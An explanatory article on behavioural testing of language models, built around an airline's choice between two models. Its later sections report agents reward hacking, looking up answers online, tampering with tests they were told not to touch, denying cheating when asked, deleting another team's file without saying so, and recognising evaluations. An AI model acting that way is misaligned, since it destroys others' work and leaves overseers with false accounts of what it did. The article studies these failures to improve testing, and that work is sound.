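*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) tests software that detects hate speech. It combines templates with contrasts, and its designers chose what to test more carefully than most. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 organisations that deal with online hate. Several interviewees complained that moderation systems removed posts by people who quoted hateful remarks to object to them. The researchers drew up 59 candidate behaviours and kept 29, leaving out those, such as hateful humour, where people disagree about the right label.

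HateCheck started with 3,901 short cases, most of them from templates, and five trained annotators labelled each one. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the case and all others from the same template were discarded, which left 3,728. Eighteen of the tests use hateful text, and the other 11 use harmless text that contrasts with it, such as "I love immigrants" in contrast to "I hate immigrants".

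Perspective, a moderation service from Google's Jigsaw unit, did best overall in December 2020. It recognised 89.5% of the hateful cases, but correctly labelled as harmless only 3.8% of negated sentences like "No Muslim deserves to die" and 15.6% of posts that quoted hate to condemn it. SiftNinja, another commercial product, got 96.2% of the negated sentences right because it labelled nearly everything harmless. It recognised only 9.0% of the hateful cases.

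A model that labelled every message a complaint would pass all 60 of the airline's sentences, so B's low failure rate might partly reflect a bias towards that label. HateCheck's contrasts guard against this weakness. The staff can check for the bias by removing the negation from the template, so that the four verbs and five nouns make 20 compliments, such as "I love the food". A model that handles negation should get both sets right.

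*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the method to ten languages, and *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) extended it to Southeast Asia. Language models translated 655 templates into Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, and native speakers corrected the results. The researchers also had to choose the target groups again for each country and drop the tests on reclaimed slurs, which had no equivalent. Native speakers checked 16,415 cases, and 13,579 met the standard, which required three annotators to agree. Tests involving slang were the hardest for the models. If the airline's customers also write in Thai, its staff should ask a Thai speaker to write some templates from scratch.

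Language models can now do more of the test writing. *LLM-based NLG Evaluation* (2024) describes AdaTest, a 2022 successor to CheckList in which a language model proposes tests under a person's guidance, and reports that AdaTest made users five to ten times better at finding bugs. In *SYNTHEVAL* (2024), a language model generates a large, varied set of unlabelled sentences, the method picks out a difficult subset, and people look in that subset for patterns they can turn into proper tests.

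### How current models do

The strongest current models pass nearly all of HateCheck. In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) ran the full suite with a definition of hate speech in the prompt. They report macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and gives equal weight to the hateful and harmless labels. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 0.976 and its GPT-5.6 Luna 0.974, so Sol got about 2% of cases wrong. Perspective's 2020 results work out to a macro-F1 of about 0.70 on the same cases.

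Weaker models still fail many of the tests. A two-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 scored only 0.483 in the same experiment. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports that Llama 3 mislabelled about 94% of posts that quoted hate to condemn it, which is worse than Perspective did in 2020. An airline that picks a small model to save money therefore can't assume it will perform as well as the largest ones. But the airline doesn't always have to pay for the largest. Jev, a commercial service that chooses among fixed answers, scored 0.960 at about 3% of GPT-6 Sol's cost.

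HateCheck's cases have been public for years, and Paschalides and colleagues could not rule out that the models had seen them in training. The same models did much worse on collections of real posts. GPT-6 Sol scored 0.682 on one set of comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter. However, real posts are more ambiguous than HateCheck's cases, and people disagree more about their labels.

Even recent commercial models still have trouble with negation in questions. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, took questions from six benchmarks and added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means", which turns "What is the capital of Spain?" into "What is not the capital of Spain?". A language model screened the pairs for grammar and clarity, leaving about 105,000. The researchers counted only questions that a model had answered correctly in their original form,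 and checked whether the model changed its answer after the negation was added. This is a directional test, since the answer should change but any city other than Madrid would be correct.

GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer in 52.0% of these cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 39.7%. BERT made much the same mistake when it named Mark as the person who is not an actor. Hardly anyone would ask such questions in earnest, but a customer might well ask "Which of these fares does not include a bag?" The open models that Yoon and colleagues tested repeated their original answer more often when their confidence in it was higher.

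Two other studies also found weaker performance on negation. In *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026), most models were nearly perfect on positive prompts and all were significantly worse on negated ones, although their internal scores did respond to the negation. *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues, 2025) applied CheckList-style changes to 50 yes-or-no questions. Without examples or background text, GPT-4o passed 66% of the negation cases and 86% of the typo cases, while Gemini 2.0 Flash passed 60% and 72%. With only 50 questions, each of these figures could be off by more than ten points. At least one negation was also doubtful, because it replaced "common" with "not uncommon", which means much the same, while the test's formal rule required the opposite answer.

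None of these five studies from 2025 and 2026 repeated the original sentiment tests, so they don't show whether a current model still misreads "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". The airline can find out for models A and B in a few minutes, because Ribeiro and colleagues released their tests with the software.

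## Testing models that write free text or act as agents

Sentiment tests are quick to score because a program can compare the model's label with the expected one. The airline also wants draft replies, and two good replies to the same customer may not share a sentence. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications*, say this open-ended output weakens tests that look for an exact match with an expected answer. What counts as a good reply also depends on the earlier conversation and any documents the system looks up, so the same message may need different replies on different days.

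Agents are even harder to test. An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by running commands or changing bookings, and chooses each step after seeing the result of the last. If the airline later wants a model to rebook passengers, its staff will need a copy of the booking system to test it on, a task, and a list of what the agent may and may not do. They must check the steps as well as the outcome, because an agent could find a passenger a seat by cancelling someone else's booking.

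Testers have several ways to decide whether a case has passed, and most serious evaluations combine them.

| Who or what decides | Example at the airline | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A program | The draft has the booking reference and fewer than 150 words | Whether the draft is any good |
| A relation between answers | Rewording the question leaves the promised refund the same | An answer that is wrong every time |
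| A model grader | Does the draft answer every question the customer asked? | Faults hidden by length or fluent style |
| A person | Does the draft promise more than the airline owes? | Rare faults, because people can read only a sample |

### Exact checks and slightly varied instructions

A program grades the same response the same way every time and costs almost nothing to run. IFEval, a popular benchmark of 541 prompts, uses only programs for grading. Its prompts contain 25 kinds of instruction that code can check, such as writing at least 400 words. By late 2025 the best models scored about 96%.

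Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, tested whether small changes to the prompt affect such scores. They added nine variants of each prompt. Three reworded it, three added a further instruction that didn't conflict with the original, and three changed the requirement slightly, for instance from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". A model got credit only if it passed all ten versions of a prompt. Of the 46 models, GPT-5 did best, but its score fell from 95.9% on the original prompts to 78.4%. The smallest version of Qwen3 fell from 58.0% to 22.2%. The stricter rule also changed the ranking, moving Google's Gemma 3 27B from 17th to seventh among the 26 open models.

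Some of this drop comes from requiring ten passes instead of one. If GPT-5 passed each prompt 95.9% of the time and its failures were independent, it would pass all ten in only 0.959¹⁰, or 66%, of cases. It did better than that because its failures tended to fall on the same cases. The drop to 78.4% could therefore occur even if the variants were no harder than the originals. But a model with a nearly perfect score still failed at least one close variant in about a fifth of cases, which matters to the airline because its customers will ask for the same thing in many ways.

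Rewording lowered pass rates the least. GPT-5 passed the original and all three reworded versions in 90.4% of cases, compared with 86.5% when the variants added an extra instruction. However, the checks only test whether a response follows the instructions, so a meaningless response of the right length would pass a length test.

### Relations between answers

When testers can't write down the right answer in advance, they may still know how the answers to two related inputs should compare. A rule for how they should compare is called a metamorphic relation, and CheckList's invariance and directional tests are examples. Relations can also be numerical. If the fare rules refund half the price of a ticket, doubling the price in a customer's message should double the refund in the draft. A program can extract the two amounts and compare them, even if the two drafts are worded differently.

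Feng (2026), in *JevBench*, gives a formal definition for models that return probabilities over fixed answers, such as which team should handle a request. A relation consists of a condition that determines when it applies, a change to the question, and a law that the answers must obey. For example, let *p* be the probability of "yes" to "Does the customer ask for a refund?" and *p′* the probability of "yes" to the opposite question. The two should add up to 1, and Feng allows a deviation of 0.05:

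|*p* + *p′* − 1| ≤ 0.05

A model that answers 0.80 and 0.25 just passes. Another law is that two things can't both be true with a higher probability than either one alone:

*p*(A and B) ≤ min( *p*(A), *p*(B) )

If a model gives A a probability of 0.60, B 0.70 and the combination 0.66, it breaks this law by 0.06 and fails.

JevBench has 50 such relations. Feng ran 1,200 tests on 21 openly released models, using invented emails, contracts and other texts. The models scored between 56.5 and 83.9 out of 100 for coherence. They had the most trouble with negation. In some tests, Feng made the opposite question by putting a fixed phrase before the original, asking whether it was false that the answer was yes. The two probabilities added up correctly in only 7% of these tests, compared with 42% when the opposite question was worded naturally. In 87% of the failures with the fixed phrase, the model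 favoured the same answer, yes or no, to both questions.

A model that ignores its input can outscore all of them. Feng included one that gives every possible answer the same probability, and it scored 89.4. Its answers never change when someone rewords a question, and when there are two possible answers, it gives each one half, so the probabilities add up to 1. It fails only where a law requires it to divide probability according to what the answers mean. If two of four options merge, the merged option should get one half, but this model gives each of the three remaining options a third. Its accuracy was 39.8%, the same as guessing.

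Feng therefore reports accuracy beside coherence. A buyer should insist on both, because a developer could otherwise raise a model's coherence score by spreading its probabilities more evenly, without changing its preferred answers. Among the 14 models built on ordinary text generators, accuracy ranged only from 82.4% to 89.2%, while coherence ranged from 64.2 to 83.9. The differences in coherence would matter to the airline if it planned to send every message with a probability below, say, 0.7 to a human agent.

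### Reworded problems for "agents"

Metamorphic tests of longer answers depend on how testers compare the answers. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, March 2026) tested seven models on 19 science and mathematics problems, each in eight versions, including the original, a paraphrase, one with the facts in a different order and one set in a business. The researchers scored each solution by how similar its text was to a reference solution, using a small language model to measure the similarity. They counted a response as stable if this score changed by less than 0.05.

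They concluded that larger models tend to be more fragile, but their figures for the three model families with two sizes don't support this.

| Model | Similarity to reference | Stable responses | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 0.514 | 79.6% | 0.049 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.529 | 69.7% | 0.072 |
| Hermes-4-70B | 0.667 | 50.7% | 0.086 |
| Hermes-4-405B | 0.618 | 67.1% | 0.109 |
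| gpt-oss-20b | 0.445 | 27.0% | 0.211 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.441 | 64.5% | 0.143 |

The larger model was less stable in the Qwen3 family and more stable in the gpt-oss family. For Hermes, which model was more stable depends on the measure.

Similarity of text is also a doubtful way to score a calculation. A solution that copies the usual wording but ends with the wrong number may score higher than a correct one that takes another route. Comparing the final answers would have been simpler and more informative. Each model answered each version once, with randomness switched on, and a length limit may have cut off models that reason at length before they answer. All eight versions made the models do worse in some cases, but only one lowered every model's average score. That version added contrasts with other scenarios, and the researchers say it doesn't strictly preserve the meaning. Despite the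 paper's title, the models used no tools. The study is a reasonable template for a test but weak evidence about how agents behave.

### Model graders and how to calibrate them

A simple program can't check some requirements, such as whether a draft answers every question a customer asked. A model grader can judge drafts against written criteria, and it can grade thousands of them overnight.

Model graders tend to favour longer answers, answers in a particular position, and possibly answers from their own model family. When Lianmin Zheng and colleagues tested graders in 2023, even GPT-4 reached the same verdict in only about two-thirds of cases after they swapped the order of the two answers. The wording of the grader's instructions can also change the result, as the SQuAD rankings showed. Testers can reduce these errors by presenting each pair in both orders and counting a win only if the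 grader picks the same answer both times. They can also give the grader the relevant fare rule so it doesn't rely on memory.

These steps don't remove the need to compare the grader with people. Let *t* be the true share of good drafts, *h* the share of good drafts that the grader passes, and *f* the share of bad drafts that it passes by mistake. The grader's pass rate is then

pass rate = *ht* + *f*(1 − *t*)

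and solving for *t* gives

*t* = (pass rate − *f*) / (*h* − *f*)

In the staff's hand count, agents could send 80% of B's drafts unchanged and 70% of A's. If a grader passes 95% of good drafts and 30% of bad ones, it will report pass rates of 82% for B and 75.5% for A, which shrinks the gap from 10 points to 6.5. The formula gives B's true rate: (0.82 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 0.80.

If the grader's errors differ between models, they can reverse the models' order. A's drafts are usually twice as long as B's, and if their length leads the grader to pass 60% of A's bad drafts, A's pass rate rises to 84.5% and A appears to be the better model. The staff should therefore estimate *h* and *f* separately for each model by having people judge a random sample of its drafts. This takes a lot of reading, because only the bad drafts can be used to estimate *f*. To find about 40 bad drafts from B, they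 would have to read 200, and *f* would still have a standard error of about 7 points, which adds roughly 2 points of uncertainty to the corrected figure for B.

Human verdicts also vary. Liang (2026), in *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems*, recommends giving reviewers written criteria and examples, and regularly having two of them judge the same cases independently. If the agents and the lawyers can't agree on which drafts are fit to send, no grader can match both, and the staff need to revisit their definition of a good draft.

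### Turning published claims into tests

Developers publish system cards, which describe how a new model did in safety tests and how the developer expects it to behave. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (October 2026), Moshood, Bolante and colleagues introduced LEST, a method that treats the statements in these documents as claims to test. They applied it to statements about self-harm, violence and bias in the system cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

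Three researchers found 56 safety claims and judged that an outsider could test 29 of them by prompting the model. Most of the others concerned internal workings or tests that outsiders can't repeat. The researchers then searched SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and found prompts that tested only 17 of the 29 claims. A benchmark can therefore cover the same broad subject as a claim without testing the claim.

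For 11 claims, the right check was whether the model refused a harmful request, and the benchmark covered nine of those claims. Both models refused more than 95% of the 97 original prompts. LEST then used software to produce 1,836 altered versions, for example by replacing words with synonyms or changing the social group mentioned. Three model graders voted on whether each reply was a refusal. They flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original request but complied with the altered one.

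When people read these 312 cases, they confirmed 19 (6.1%) as failures. In 159 cases, the alteration had removed the harmful intent, so answering was not a failure. In many of the others, the model had not really complied. The 6.1% does not measure the graders' accuracy, because the unconfirmed cases came from both grader errors and faulty test cases.

When real failures are rare, even a fairly accurate grader will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 6 cases in 1,000 are real failures, and a grader catches them all but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will flag about 56 cases, of which only 6 are real failures. Faulty test cases are also more common among the apparent failures. In a sample of 150 altered prompts, 89% had kept their harmful intent, but only 28% of the prompts behind flagged cases had. An airline that checks a random sample of its test cases and finds them sound should still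 read the ones its models fail.

By the researchers' count, the 19 confirmed failures contradicted six of the nine claims. That is a useful result from a fairly small test, but some of the contradictions are debatable. In one, Claude Opus 4.8 refused to list slurs against one ethnic group, then listed slurs against another when the wording changed, and did so again in four more runs. The failure is real, but the claim it supposedly contradicts, that the model "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs", came from a discussion of its results on BBQ's multiple-choice questions. The reviewers agreed only moderately (0.46, where 1 is perfect) on which claims a failure to refuse would contradict. The true number of failures could also be higher, because nobody read the replies that the graders had passed.

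The airline can do the same with a supplier's promises and with its own requirements. Liang proposes writing the tests before anyone adjusts the prompt or picks a model, and turning every failure found later into a permanent test. In one of his examples, a support assistant must back each statement about eligibility with an approved policy document. He offers no evidence that this approach produces better systems, but writing the tests first makes it harder to change the passing threshold after seeing the scores.

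### Models that write and run the tests

Language models now write many of these tests. Dong and colleagues had one model write the prompt variants and another check them against the scoring code. The second model caught 2,997 of 3,000 cases with errors the researchers had planted, though accidental errors may be harder to spot. LEST mostly used simpler software for its alterations, and reviewers found only 66% of a sample of its prompts understandable.

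Feng's procedure for JevBench avoids much of the labelling. A program first chooses the facts of a case and works out the correct answers from them. A language model then writes an email or chat log that contains those facts, without seeing the questions. A second model, from a different family, reads the text and lists the facts it finds, and the program discards the text if they don't match the ones it chose. The airline could produce thousands of messages about lost bags and changed flights this way, each with a known label. They would supplement its real messages but couldn't replace them, since angry complaints written by a model may be tidier than those from real customers.

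Other tools run the whole test, including Petri and Bloom, which Anthropic released as open-source software in late 2025. With Petri, a tester describes a situation in a few sentences. An "auditor" model then plays the user in a conversation with the tested model, makes up the results of any tools that model uses, and adapts to its replies over many turns. A grader model then scores the conversation for worrying behaviour. Bloom starts from a description of one behaviour, such as flattering a user's false beliefs. It generates and runs many scenarios that might bring out the behaviour, then estimates how often it appears.

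Petri is better suited to searching for unknown problems, and Bloom to measuring a known one. The airline might have an auditor play a passenger who demands a refund ten times, growing angrier each time. Single-sentence templates could not test this. But the auditor responds to what the model says, so A and B would not face identical conversations. To compare them fairly, the staff should start both models from the same situations and run each situation several times. They would also have to calibrate the grader, as with any test that uses one.

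### Agents that cheat

An agent can pass a test without doing the task. NIST traces this to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. A model that is rewarded for using a loophole may learn to use loopholes. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in the scoring code to get impossibly high scores. When asked, the same models disavowed such strategies, so they had not simply misunderstood what users wanted.

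Testers who look only at the result will count a run as a success even if the agent looked up the answer. On Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles, NIST found three instances in which GPT-5 solved a task by finding the solution online, and one in which OpenAI's o3 did. On SWE-bench Verified, an agent could look up newer versions of the code that already contained the fix. The testers discovered this by reading records of what the agents did.

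Because nobody can read thousands of such records by hand, AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, uses a model grader to read each agent's full sequence of reasoning and actions. The grader counts a run as cheating if the agent breaks an explicit rule or goes outside the permitted scope of the task. AISI estimated how much the grader misses by running it on cheating that people had already found, and it treats the grader's results as lower bounds. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models in AISI's July 2026 tests cheated on security tasks. Most would not admit it when asked, so testers can't rely on an agent's own account.

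Evaluators can also build a test around a particular temptation to cheat. In one test from *Why do models task game*, an agent has to make a chart appear in under 150 milliseconds without spoiling how it looks. A script measures both speed and appearance, but the project's automatic checks cover neither. The agent cheats if it marks the work as ready for review without meeting both requirements. A task like this needs a precise definition of cheating, because an agent that tries, fails and reports the failure has behaved well.

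Gray Swan, a security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of such behaviour, in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios use 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

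| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The agent that deleted the file would have passed a test that measured only free space. Capability scores can therefore miss this behaviour or even reward it. The cheating rate also does not measure honesty in general. Astra cheated least, but it often guessed in Artificial Analysis's test of factual questions.

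A difference as large as the one between 0.8% and 62.8% is unlikely to be noise, but small differences deserve caution. A model would score 0.8% if it cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24, so one more scenario of that kind could double its rate. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to stop them leaking into training data, which also prevents outsiders from checking what it counts as cheating. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) relays the argument that such cheating is a warning about settings where more is at stake. The argument is plausible, and it is reason enough for the airline to test an agent before giving it access to bookings. However, the tracker's scenarios are ordinary tasks and don't measure how models behave in higher-stakes settings.

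### Models that recognise a test

All of these methods depend on a model behaving in a test as it would in use. Some models now write in their reasoning that they think they are being tested. *When agents prefer hacking to failure* reports that agents given impossible programming tasks often tampered with the tasks' tests to pass, even when the prompt forbade it. Claude Opus 4 sometimes stated that it was in an evaluation and sometimes that it was in real use, so the researchers could compare how often it cheated in each case.

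Such a comparison is a sensible start, but it can mislead. The runs in which a model mentions a test may differ in other ways, such as having odder tasks. A model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it. Recognising a test could improve a model's behaviour, if the model infers that someone will check, or worsen it, if the model infers that no real person will be harmed.

A metamorphic relation gives a cleaner check. The airline's staff could run the same rebooking request many times in two versions, one for "Test Passenger" with the reference ABC123 and one with a realistic name and reference. Nothing relevant to the task differs between the versions, so the agent should take equivalent actions in both. If it breaks the rules more often in one version, the test results depend on how real the request looks.

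Agreement between the two versions is less conclusive, because the agent might have recognised both as tests. Staff can make this less likely by building cases from real requests, with the names changed and the typos left in. They can also have the agent propose actions for live requests, with a person deciding whether to carry them out, and compare how often it breaks the rules there and in the tests.

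## What passed and failed tests do and do not show

People can draw the wrong conclusion from a test result even if the model behaves in the test exactly as it would in use. Model A mislabelled 12 of the airline's 60 negated compliments and model B mislabelled 2. Before the staff conclude that A is worse, they should check that the test isn't faulty and work out how much the difference would matter to customers.

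### When the test is at fault

A model can fail a test because it has no label for the correct answer. BERT failed 94.6% of Ribeiro and colleagues' plainly neutral sentences, such as "The company is Australian", and RoBERTa failed 81.8%, but both had learned only positive and negative labels. Luz de Araujo and Roth later ran the sentiment tests on a similar BERT model and found an average confidence of 0.97, so its scores can seldom have fallen in the middle range that counted as neutral. The failures matter to anyone who needs a neutral label, but they are not evidence that BERT misread the sentences.

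High confidence can also make a test impossible to fail. One CheckList test adds "I used to think" before an opinion, and a model passes if it does not become more confident in its label. A model that is already almost certain has no room to become more confident, so it passes whether or not the added words affect its output.

The answer key can be wrong too. Luz de Araujo and Roth found and corrected a test in CheckList's released files that labelled pairs such as "Is Rachel faithful to Christian?" and "Is Christian faithful to Rachel?" as duplicates. The original paper prints the right label for this test and reports that RoBERTa failed every case. This is odd because RoBERTa also wrongly called every pair like "Is Nicole related to Heather?" and "Is Heather related to Nicole?" different questions. A model that treats any swap of names as a new question should pass the "faithful" test.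 If the faulty key produced the published figure, RoBERTa's 100% failure rate was a perfect score. The paper doesn't settle this, but a failure rate of exactly 100% on an easy test is a good reason to check the labels.

### What a clean pass rules out

Suppose B had passed all 60 sentences. If its true failure rate on such sentences is *p*, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. The largest *p* that would still produce a clean pass one time in 20 comes from

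(1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

A model that passes all 60 cases in a test could still have a failure rate of about 5%. For *n* cases with no failures, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 300 cases without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000.

The airline's 60 sentences are not independent, though, because they come from one template. If B's answer depended only on which of the three negations a sentence used, the staff would have only three independent observations, and the limit would be 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%. The right limit is probably between 5% and 63%. In Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment, people with the template software produced 198 cases per test, which would give a limit of 1.5% if the cases were independent, but most of them differed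 only in the words that filled the slots.

The limit also applies only to the kind of sentence tested. When the commercial sentiment services passed CheckList's fairness test, Ribeiro and colleagues concluded only that the services were "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests".

### From a failure rate to errors in use

A failure rate describes only the test's cases, and customers may rarely write anything like them. Suppose negated compliments occur in 2% of the airline's messages (an invented figure). A's 20% failure rate would then produce errors in 0.4% of all messages, and B's 3.3% in 0.07%. Over a year of a million messages, A would make 4,000 errors and B about 670.

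The staff shouldn't subtract this difference from A's one-point lead on real messages. Their sample of 1,000 contains about 20 negated compliments, so A's score of 81% already reflects its mistakes on them.

The calculation also assumes that customers use the three negations equally often, as the template does. A better estimate weights each pattern by its share of real messages:

errors in use = Σ (share of messages with pattern *i*) × (failure rate on pattern *i*)

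A failed none of the sentences with "didn't", 10% of those with "didn't exactly" and 50% of those with "can't say I". If 90% of customers' negated compliments use "didn't" and 5% use each of the others, A's failure rate on them falls from 20% to 3%, and these errors fall to 0.06% of all messages. The 2% share of messages that are negated compliments is also uncertain, since 20 cases in 1,000 are compatible with a true share from 1.3% to 3.1%.

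A model can do much worse on a behavioural test than on ordinary text. BERT failed most of CheckList's sentences with a late negation, but in SST-2's film reviews, those containing a negation were hardly harder for it than the rest. They made up just under a fifth of the reviews and accounted for about a fifth of its errors, or about 1.5 of the 7.3 points it lost overall.

A rare error can still be serious. The staff should ask what happens to a complaint that the model classifies as praise, and whether the errors mostly affect one group. For example, if "can't say I" is common among older customers, an overall error rate of 0.06% would hide worse service for them.

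### Tests written by experts, and tests written to fool a model

Bowman and Dahl accept that expert-written tests are useful for diagnosing particular failures, but they object to using them as broad benchmarks. Researchers who write the items control the data used to judge their own systems. They may unintentionally favour the features of language that their field already studies, and everyone who uses the benchmark then focuses on those features. An airline that relied on CheckList's ten capabilities could have the same problem, because they don't include sarcasm, which angry passengers probably use often.

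Another approach is to let many people hunt for faults in a live model. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) introduced an online platform for this. A person tries to write examples that the model gets wrong, and sees at once how it labels each one. Other people check that the model's label really is wrong. The organisers can then train a better model on the results and start another round.

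The case for Dynabench is that ordinary benchmarks saturate quickly and measure the average case, while the worst case matters more in critical systems that deal with people. On its first four tasks, between 33% and 44% of the examples were confirmed model errors. The people writing the examples were trying to cause errors, so these figures don't measure error rates in normal use. Dynabench's hate-speech project gives better evidence that the method helps, because the model produced by four rounds scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate test.

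Bowman and Dahl's main objection is that a test made only of one model's errors leaves out everything that model does well. A new model's score doesn't drop if it is worse at those things, so it can rank first by making different mistakes, even if it doesn't make fewer. On the airline's full set of 1,000 messages, A scores 81% and B 80%. If the staff kept only the 190 messages that A mislabelled, A would score 0% and B 26%, because B got 50 of them right. If they kept only B's 200 errors, B would score 0% and A 30%, so the ranking would depend on whose errors they kept.

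Kiela and colleagues had anticipated much of this. They suggest using several models as the target, giving writers real sentences to start from, and testing on every earlier round as well as on ordinary data. They concede that nobody can allow for models that don't exist yet. They also admit that the method is expensive, at about $1 per example in one dataset, compared with $0.50 to $0.64 in two ordinary ones, but they hope the tests will last longer.

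Bowman and Dahl would rather spend the money on larger, better-checked ordinary benchmarks, although they estimate that 500,000 items with ten labels each would cost over $1 million. They would add occasional contests that measure how hard it is to fool each of several systems. The airline could hold one in an afternoon by giving its agents the same number of attempts against A and B and counting each model's confirmed errors. Neither model would have an advantage, because the agents would be trying to fool both.

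The two sides disagree less than they seem to. In a talk based on Bowman and Dahl's paper, Bowman called Dynabench's method a promising way to spot problems in a model's behaviour. Kiela and colleagues want ordinary data alongside adversarial data. They still disagree about whether scores on adversarial data can rank models or measure their ability.

The evidence on that question mostly favours Bowman and Dahl. *Towards more meaningful benchmarks for natural language understanding* (Potts, 2021) describes a sentiment project on Dynabench in which the target model scored 33.3% on the new test and people scored about 90%. But only 19% of the sentences people wrote had fooled the model. Its score was exactly 33.3% on each of the three labels, the same as guessing, which suggests the figure reflects how the team selected the test items.

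Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested this more systematically with 18 models and four datasets. They used an algorithm to discard items that were easy for a chosen "adversary" model, and repeated this with different adversaries. On MNLI, the inference dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, where guessing would give 33%. The scores were then so close that a few items could reorder the models, and the ranking changed with the adversary. Models built on the same base as the adversary did especially badly. The filter also kept a disproportionate number of items on which human annotators disagreed.

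Bowman co-wrote the paper, so it isn't an independent assessment of his argument. It also mainly covers automatic filtering rather than people writing new examples. Phang and colleagues saw similar signs in two human-written datasets, but two are too few for a firm conclusion.

*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) examined whether adversarial examples are good for training. The researchers randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions either to fool a model or with no model present. All worked from the same pool of Wikipedia passages, and those trying to fool a model earned a bonus for each success. The researchers then trained three models on equal amounts of each kind of question. Training on adversarial questions usually improved performance on other adversarial tests but usually reduced it on a varied set of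 12 other datasets.

Keeping only the questions that fooled BERT seems to have caused most of the loss in accuracy. On the original question-answering data, RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer 51.0% of the time after training on ordinary questions, 50.6% after training on a random sample of the questions people wrote to fool BERT, whether or not they succeeded, and 41.4% after training only on those that did. The loss on this dataset almost disappeared when the researchers mixed in the original training data, as Kiela and colleagues recommend. The study also covered only one round of collection, and *Dynatask* (2022) mentions later work that found benefits from several.

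### Learning the skill or learning the test

If the airline tells A's supplier about the negation failures, the supplier may train A on similar sentences. A could then pass the test because it has learned either to handle negation or to recognise the template.

To tell these apart, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022), in *Checking HateCheck*, trained BERT models on part of HateCheck and held other parts back. The models became much better at new cases from the tests they had trained on. They also improved on tests that were held back entirely, and more so on target groups they had not seen. But they showed no significant change on a whole class of tests, such as all those on negation, when that class was held back. The models' scores on ordinary tweets fell after the training.

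One harmless tweet read "I want scholarship to study", with a space between every letter. Before the training, a model gave a 98% probability that the tweet was harmless, and afterwards 1%. HateCheck includes hateful messages with odd spelling and spacing but no harmless messages written that way, so the model had apparently learned to treat odd spacing as a sign of hate.

Luz de Araujo and Roth later repeated the experiment with CheckList's tests for three tasks. They combined the pass rate and the score on ordinary data into a harmonic mean, an average that is low if either part is low. The table shows models trained first on ordinary data and then on a mixture of ordinary data and tests.

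| Task | No training on tests | Trained on the same tests | Test held back | Whole capability held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 72.9 | 93.9 | 90.0 | 80.4 |
| Duplicate questions | 74.7 | 94.3 | 79.2 | 75.9 |
| Reading comprehension | 67.6 | 89.8 | 68.2 | 63.5 |

Much of the gain in sentiment analysis carried over to tests the model had not seen, but almost none of the gain in reading comprehension did. An evaluator who looked only at the reading tests the model had seen would have mistaken a 22-point gain for better reading.

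Leaving ordinary data out of the second stage was far worse. The reading model's rate of exact answers on SQuAD fell from 84.6% to 3.8%, though its combined score implies it still passed about nine in ten of the behavioural tests. Some of these models had learned to answer ordinary questions with the first word of the passage or a full stop, and an answer that never changes passes most invariance tests.

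Luz de Araujo and Roth advise against training on behavioural tests for now. They used BERT, and a much larger model might learn more of the underlying skill. Either way, the airline can protect itself by describing faults to the supplier in general terms, keeping some tests private (including all the tests for one or two capabilities), and rerunning its ordinary messages after every fix.

### Old failures and new models

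A real failure can be out of date by the time someone cites it. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang added distracting sentences to SQuAD passages. One passage named John Elway as the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. After they added a line saying that quarterback Leland Stanford had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", a model answered Stanford instead of Elway. The best system's score fell from 81 to 39. In the results Potts shows, the system that did best on the altered passages had ranked seventh of 16 on the originals.

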